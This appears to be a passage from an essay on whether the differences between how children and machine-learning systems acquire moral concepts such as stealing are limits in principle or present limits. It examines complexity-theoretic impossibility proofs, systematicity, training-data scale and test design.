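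Having been hurt hardly matters for pairing the relations in two cases. A reader can match a threat, a secret and a demand in one story with those in another without having been in either situation. It may matter for what she carries over from one case to the other. A girl who remembers howling over her truck may conclude that the pupil should credit the classmate whose idea he copied, and also feel some of the same anger on the classmate's behalf. A machine without interests could reach the same conclusion but wouldn't feel the anger. Having been hurt therefore seems to contribute mostly to being moved. It may also help a young child notice that the loss is what matters about theft, though a machine could learn that from other people's accounts.

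Arguing contributes more to understanding, because it teaches a child which reasons other people accept. She learns that the owner will accept "you said I could" but not "he wasn't using it." A machine could learn this without having a complaint of its own, by defending a classmate's interests as a lawyer defends a client's. But people who argue about whether copying music is stealing are also deciding what "stealing" will cover, and musicians and listeners have a say partly because they have something to lose. A machine with nothing to lose might have no right to a say, but it could still follow the argument.

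## Is the gap one of principle or of present limits?

A gap in principle is a difference between people and learning machines that no amount of data, computation or redesign could remove. A difference that falls well short of this standard can still last for decades. Some arguments against machine learning are not specific to morality. If no machine could learn, combine ideas or match situations as people do, then no machine could learn about theft that way either.

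### Who took whose truck

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the boy took the girl's truck can also think that the girl took the boy's. They explained this by supposing that the mind builds thoughts out of symbols. Someone with symbols for *boy*, *girl* and *take*, and a rule for combining them, can form both thoughts. A neural network learns associations between patterns of activity, and nothing in its design guarantees that a network capable of one thought will be capable of the other. An engineer could wire a network to handle symbols, but then the symbols would explain why thought is systematic, and the network would only be the hardware they ran on.

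This matters for morality because a learner that can't swap the roles can't tell a thief from a victim. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were attacking a theory of the human mind, not predicting what machines could do. Ordinary computer programs handle symbols, and the Structure-Mapping Engine keeps the taker and the owner apart. So even if Fodor and Pylyshyn were entirely right, they had found a limit of one kind of network, which a redesign could remove.

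Redesign may not be necessary. Yang and colleagues found that training alone had produced attention heads in Llama that turn words into roles and back again. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that such a network merely implements symbols, as they predicted. They may be right, but then there would be no gap, because the network would have what they said systematic thought requires.

A weaker version of their complaint still holds. They wanted to explain why a thinker has to be systematic, and a network seems to become systematic only if its training is varied enough. Li and Webb's networks, for instance, failed when roles were reversed if each word had always kept the same role in training. But engineers can supply that variety. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a network trained on a long stream of small invented languages could combine new words about as systematically as people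 did, and made some of the same mistakes.

### A proof that learning is too hard

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can create a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They grant an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, error-free data and any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so the kind of program Dr. Ingenia wants does exist.

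The data consist of pairs, each with a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, *b*. The engineer can draw as many pairs as needed from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair comes up. For each situation, some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

chance of a human-like behaviour ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

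Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |Bₛ| is the number that are human-like in situation *s*, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the score from guessing. If 2 of 8 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time and the program must do slightly better. The margin ε (epsilon) may shrink as *n*, the length of the situation's description, grows, but not too fast. For some fixed number *d*, it must stay above 1/nᵈ once *n* is large. The engineer may also fail on most attempts, provided the chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

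A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows too quickly with the size of its input, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in practice.

The proof borrows a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Someone receives samples that each pair a string of digits with a single 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts that last digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to say which. Van Rooij and colleagues reason as follows:

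1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves the engineer's problem.
2. Give it Hirahara's samples, treating each string as a situation and the last digit as the behaviour.
3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, the samples come from the first case. If it doesn't, they almost certainly come from the second.

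The fast learning method would therefore give a fast solution to Hirahara's problem. Under an assumption that most computer scientists accept, no such solution exists, so no such learning method exists either.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They extend the conclusion to single abilities, including analogy, because people can use these in an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because if the parts could be made and joined quickly, so could the whole mind, which their argument rules out. They think that a system that seems human-like has just not been tested hard enough.

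Even if all of this is right, it does not show that the gap is one of principle. With unlimited time, the engineer could try every program up to the permitted length. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a human-like program is possible in principle, and quote Fodor's remark that "flying pigs are also possible in principle". But a practical limit as severe as the one they describe would be almost as discouraging as a gap in principle.

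### Which data the proof is about

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of the distribution D changes between the informal description and the proof. D is first described as what people do in various situations, but the proof allows any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof relies on this broader definition because Hirahara's samples have no connection with human behaviour. It therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that they all fail on the distribution of human behaviour.

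To show that something is wrong with the argument, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The proof would apply equally to sorting pictures by whether they are brighter or darker than a given value. That task is plainly easy, so it isn't enough to reply that the networks succeeded at an intractable task by luck.

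Human behaviour largely follows patterns. Someone choosing a chess move nearly always picks a legal one, and someone describing a theft usually produces grammatical sentences. A learner can use these patterns if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they detect the same small features anywhere in an image.

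A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an unlearnable part of human behaviour that matters. Guerzhoy considers people who carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key that they use only once. No learner could predict the result without the key, but nobody would call this a failure to understand people. Guerzhoy admits that he hasn't proved the opposite claim, that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and the question remains open.

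How children learn is another reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the theorem. Suppose that whether an act counted as stealing depended on a scrambled code derived from its description. A fast program could apply the rule, but no child could learn it from examples. Children do learn what stealing is, from far fewer examples than a language model gets, so people's use of the word can't follow such a rule. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child starts with a human brain, which evolution took a very long time to produce, while the engineer starts with nothing. That is fair, but the question then becomes how hard it is to find a good starting point. The theorem doesn't settle that, because its proof makes no use of whatever structure human behaviour has.

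### Arguments that apply to children too

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses another mathematical result, "no free lunch", to argue that no learner is general in an absolute sense. Suppose there are three kinds of act, and a learner knows that the first is stealing and the second is not. If every way of labelling the three is equally likely, the third is as likely to be stealing as not, however closely it resembles either of the others, so every method of guessing is right half the time. A learner can do better only if the world favours some labellings over others and the learner's biases happen to suit the favoured ones.

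Any learner, human or machine, relies on biases to generalise from a few examples. A child who generalises well from a few rebukes does so because her biases suit the society she grows up in. Nichols and Mikhail disagree about whether those biases are specific to morality, and the same question would arise about a machine's biases.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that people live in non-ergodic environments. A die is roughly ergodic, since anyone who rolls it often enough learns how it will behave in future. In a non-ergodic environment, even a very long record may be a poor guide to what comes next.

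They are right to reject one common reply to their view, which appeals to the universal approximation theorems. These theorems show that a large enough network with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but training may never find those weights. They also reject the reply that benchmark scores keep rising, because some models were trained on the test questions and some tests are badly made.

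However, people cope in the same environments, as they did when music downloads raised new questions about stealing. They don't have an accurate model of one another, and evolution produced their brains without modelling anything. A machine that coped equally well wouldn't need to be an exact model of a person. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a machine, unlike a brain, can do only what some model written by people allows. That premise would exempt people from their argument, but it doesn't follow from the complexity of the world.

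### The cost of finding the best match

Analogy has its own computational problem, because the number of possible matches grows very quickly with the number of things compared. In the example of the toy and the idea, three things (boy, girl, truck) must be paired with three of four others (pupil, classmate, idea, credit). There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to do this, and a computer could score them all. With 10 things on each side there are 3,628,800 ways, and with 20 there are more than two billion billion. Better methods can skip many of these, but finding the best match under Gentner's theory is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large case, and most computer scientists doubt there is one. In 2008, van Rooij and other colleagues used structure mapping to illustrate how a psychological theory can require too much computation.

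People face this problem too. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the tractable cognition thesis, the widely shared assumption that human abilities must run in a realistic amount of time on limited resources. If finding the best match is intractable, people don't reliably find it either. They may consider only a few things at once, or settle for a match that is good enough.

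The Structure-Mapping Engine can also miss the best combination of matches, because it starts with the highest-scoring group and adds to it. Suppose three groups score 6, 5 and 4, and the second and third can be combined with each other but not with the first. Starting with the first gives a total of 6, while combining the other two gives 9. Starting again from the second group would find the better answer here, but a large case has too many combinations to try them all.

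So the amount of computation that matching requires does not separate machines from people. It could still lead to a difference if the two used shortcuts that failed on different cases. Researchers could test for this by giving people and machines the same stories, in which the most obvious partial match rules out the best complete one.

### Missing ingredients

In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that more data and larger networks would not be enough for machines to learn as people do, because basic ingredients were missing. Their example was the video game Frostbite, which most people play reasonably well within minutes, while the networks of the time needed hundreds of hours. People who know the game can also switch quickly to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible, because they understand what causes what. Burr and Keeling apply this argument to moral reasoning in *Building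 machines that learn and think about morality*.

The table lists their three ingredients, why each matters for moral judgment, and how far machines have acquired it.

| Ingredient | Why it matters for morality | Machines since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Models of cause and effect | A verdict can depend on what caused what | Language models often identify causes in stories, but those tested on ARCANA were unreliable at working out physical changes |
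| Intuitive physics and psychology | Blame depends on what someone intended and foresaw | Language models answer many questions about beliefs and intentions, though small changes to the questions have misled some of them |
| Building ideas from parts, and learning how to learn | A learner can form a new concept from old ones after a few examples | In-context learning and learned roles supply much of this, but the model does not keep what it learns from a prompt |

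Lake and colleagues presented the list as a plan for engineers, so it always concerned present limits. They seem to have underestimated what scale could do, since in-context learning appeared in large networks trained to predict text, without anyone designing it in. But they were right that design matters. In 2021 researchers reported that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of each game it plays, beat human testers on average across 26 Atari games, though not in every one, after about two hours of play on each.

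Burr and Keeling are not sure that moral reasoning always needs such elaborate models. A person can use her friends' reactions as a rough guide to whether an act is acceptable, which is easier than working out its consequences. Burr and Keeling also report that Lake and colleagues later accepted that other things might be necessary, including emotion, a body and learning from other people. Engineers have given machines much less of these, and it is unclear how much each contributes to having a moral concept rather than to caring about it.

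### How many words does a child hear?

The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, work from estimates that children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a five-year-old has heard roughly 10 to 35 million words. Developers usually count training text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word in English. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its 2025 model Qwen3.

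| Learner | Words, roughly | Compared with a five-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old child | 10 to 35 million | |
| Model in the larger BabyLM category | 100 million | 3 to 10 times as many |
| Llama 3.1 | 11 trillion | 300,000 to 1.1 million times |
| Qwen3 | 27 trillion | 800,000 to 2.7 million times |

These figures are rough, and Qwen3's is the roughest because its text covers many languages, but no plausible correction would make them comparable. By age five, children have used words such as "mine" and "unfair" for years, so language models evidently don't acquire moral vocabulary under the same conditions.

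A child learns from her own quarrels as well as from words. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that children learn by interacting with other people, while most language models learn from a fixed body of text. Evolution arguably also prepared children to learn this way, although it is hard to say how many words of text could replace that preparation.

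The difference in data shows that current models learn inefficiently, but not that machines must. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning design did better on the contest's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly covered grammar and simple understanding, which may take far less data to learn than morality. Nobody seems to have trained a model on only as much conversation as a child hears and then asked it Turiel's questions about hitting and pyjamas. If such a model answered as four-year-olds do, the amount of text current models use would no longer be a good reason to think that machines must learn to tell moral rules from conventions in a different way than children do.

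Similar results at similar ages would still not show that the model had learned the same way people do. Shah and colleagues warn that matching learning curves are only correlations. They recommend changing a model's training data, or the order of that data, and checking whether its development changes as a theory predicts. To test the analogy view, researchers could give one model pairs of similar moral cases close together and give another the same cases far apart.

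### When the test is the problem

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what she does on a particular occasion. A child who knows the moral of a story may fail to state it because she is shy. Gentner and Toupin had children act out stories with toys because a child may understand more of a story than she says.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should take the same care with machines. Some pictures look like television static to people, yet an image-recognition network confidently labels one of them a bagel. Some of this apparent difference in how people and the network see comes from asking them different questions. The network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer that the picture is static with a faint resemblance to a bagel. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a choice of labels and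 asked them to guess the machine's answer, people guessed correctly well above chance.

In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that language models did worse when a task made extra demands, such as producing an answer instead of choosing between two, and that the drop was larger for smaller models. The smaller models' lower scores therefore partly reflected the demands of the test, as young children's scores often do.

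The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two mistakes people make when they judge language models by human standards. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when something incidental may have caused it. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. This second one is a mistake if the question is whether a model has the concept of theft, but the difference in method is what matters if the question is whether the model acquired that concept as people do.

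Before blaming a failure on a present limit, researchers should check whether the model does better when that limit is removed. If GPT-4 failed on shuffled alphabets because it had to answer at once, it should improve when it can write out its reasoning, and the evidence so far fits this prediction. ARCANA's models may have failed because they had to write out whole grids. If so, they should do much better when choosing among finished grids, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

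Tests can also make a model look better than it is. Some models tend to answer yes, which raises their scores when yes is usually right. Shah and colleagues add that a high average can hide failure on the few questions that distinguish one theory from another. A model might score 90% on a set of moral stories by doing well on all the near analogies, despite doing badly on the far ones. Shah and colleagues recommend giving people and models tasks that make the same demands, deciding in advance which model output corresponds to which human response, and comparing several models. A close match between model and human responses on one measure may disappear on another.

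### A gap that closed

ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzle series that ARCANA imitates, shows how quickly a gap can close. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the first version in 2019 to test whether machines could work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025, after models had begun to do well on the first. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

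Fourteen months after the first score, it was no longer plausible that language models lacked something basic needed for these puzzles, unless the later model had somehow acquired it. That explanation had been reasonable when only the first score was known. The scores don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Developers can give models more time to reason and train them on published puzzles of the same kind, so a high score doesn't prove that a model learns new rules as easily as a person does.

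The puzzles also leave out most of what makes moral analogies difficult. Everything relevant is on the grid, whereas a teacher has to notice that a pupil has copied someone's idea. The examples appear beside the question, so the solver doesn't have to remember a source case or retain the pattern for later. Each puzzle has one correct answer, while people still disagree about whether copying music is stealing. Nothing on the grid can own anything or be harmed, so a solver could solve every puzzle without the concepts of owner, permission or harm.

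### Telling the two kinds of gap apart

If more data or a better design steadily narrows a gap, that is evidence of a present limit, and a gap that closes completely was never one of principle. A gap that stays open is harder to interpret, since engineers may not have had the right idea yet. Progress can also stall below the human level. It can also come from practice on one test, so improvement is more convincing if it carries over to tests that nobody trained the system for.

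Researchers should also test people and models under matched conditions, with the same information, comparable time and the same way of answering, and check that incidental details don't decide the result. A gap that disappears under these conditions came from the test. If it remains, the model probably lacks something, though perhaps only for now.

Neither kind of evidence could prove a gap in principle, because experiments can only cover machines that exist. A proof needs a premise that is true of every possible learning machine and false of people. Limited time, the inability to find the best match, and the possibility that the future won't resemble the past all fail this test, because they apply to people too. Current models, unlike people, have never had anything to lose, which could at least explain a difference. To prove a gap in principle, though, this would have to be true of every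 machine that anyone could build, and having something to lose would have to be necessary for having moral concepts, not just for caring about them.

Suppose children learned from two examples an invented word for letting someone prepare for a cancelled event, while language models of every size and design failed to learn it, even on carefully matched tests. That would be good evidence of a serious limit in how those models learn. A sceptic who called the limit permanent would still have to say what the children had that no machine could be given.
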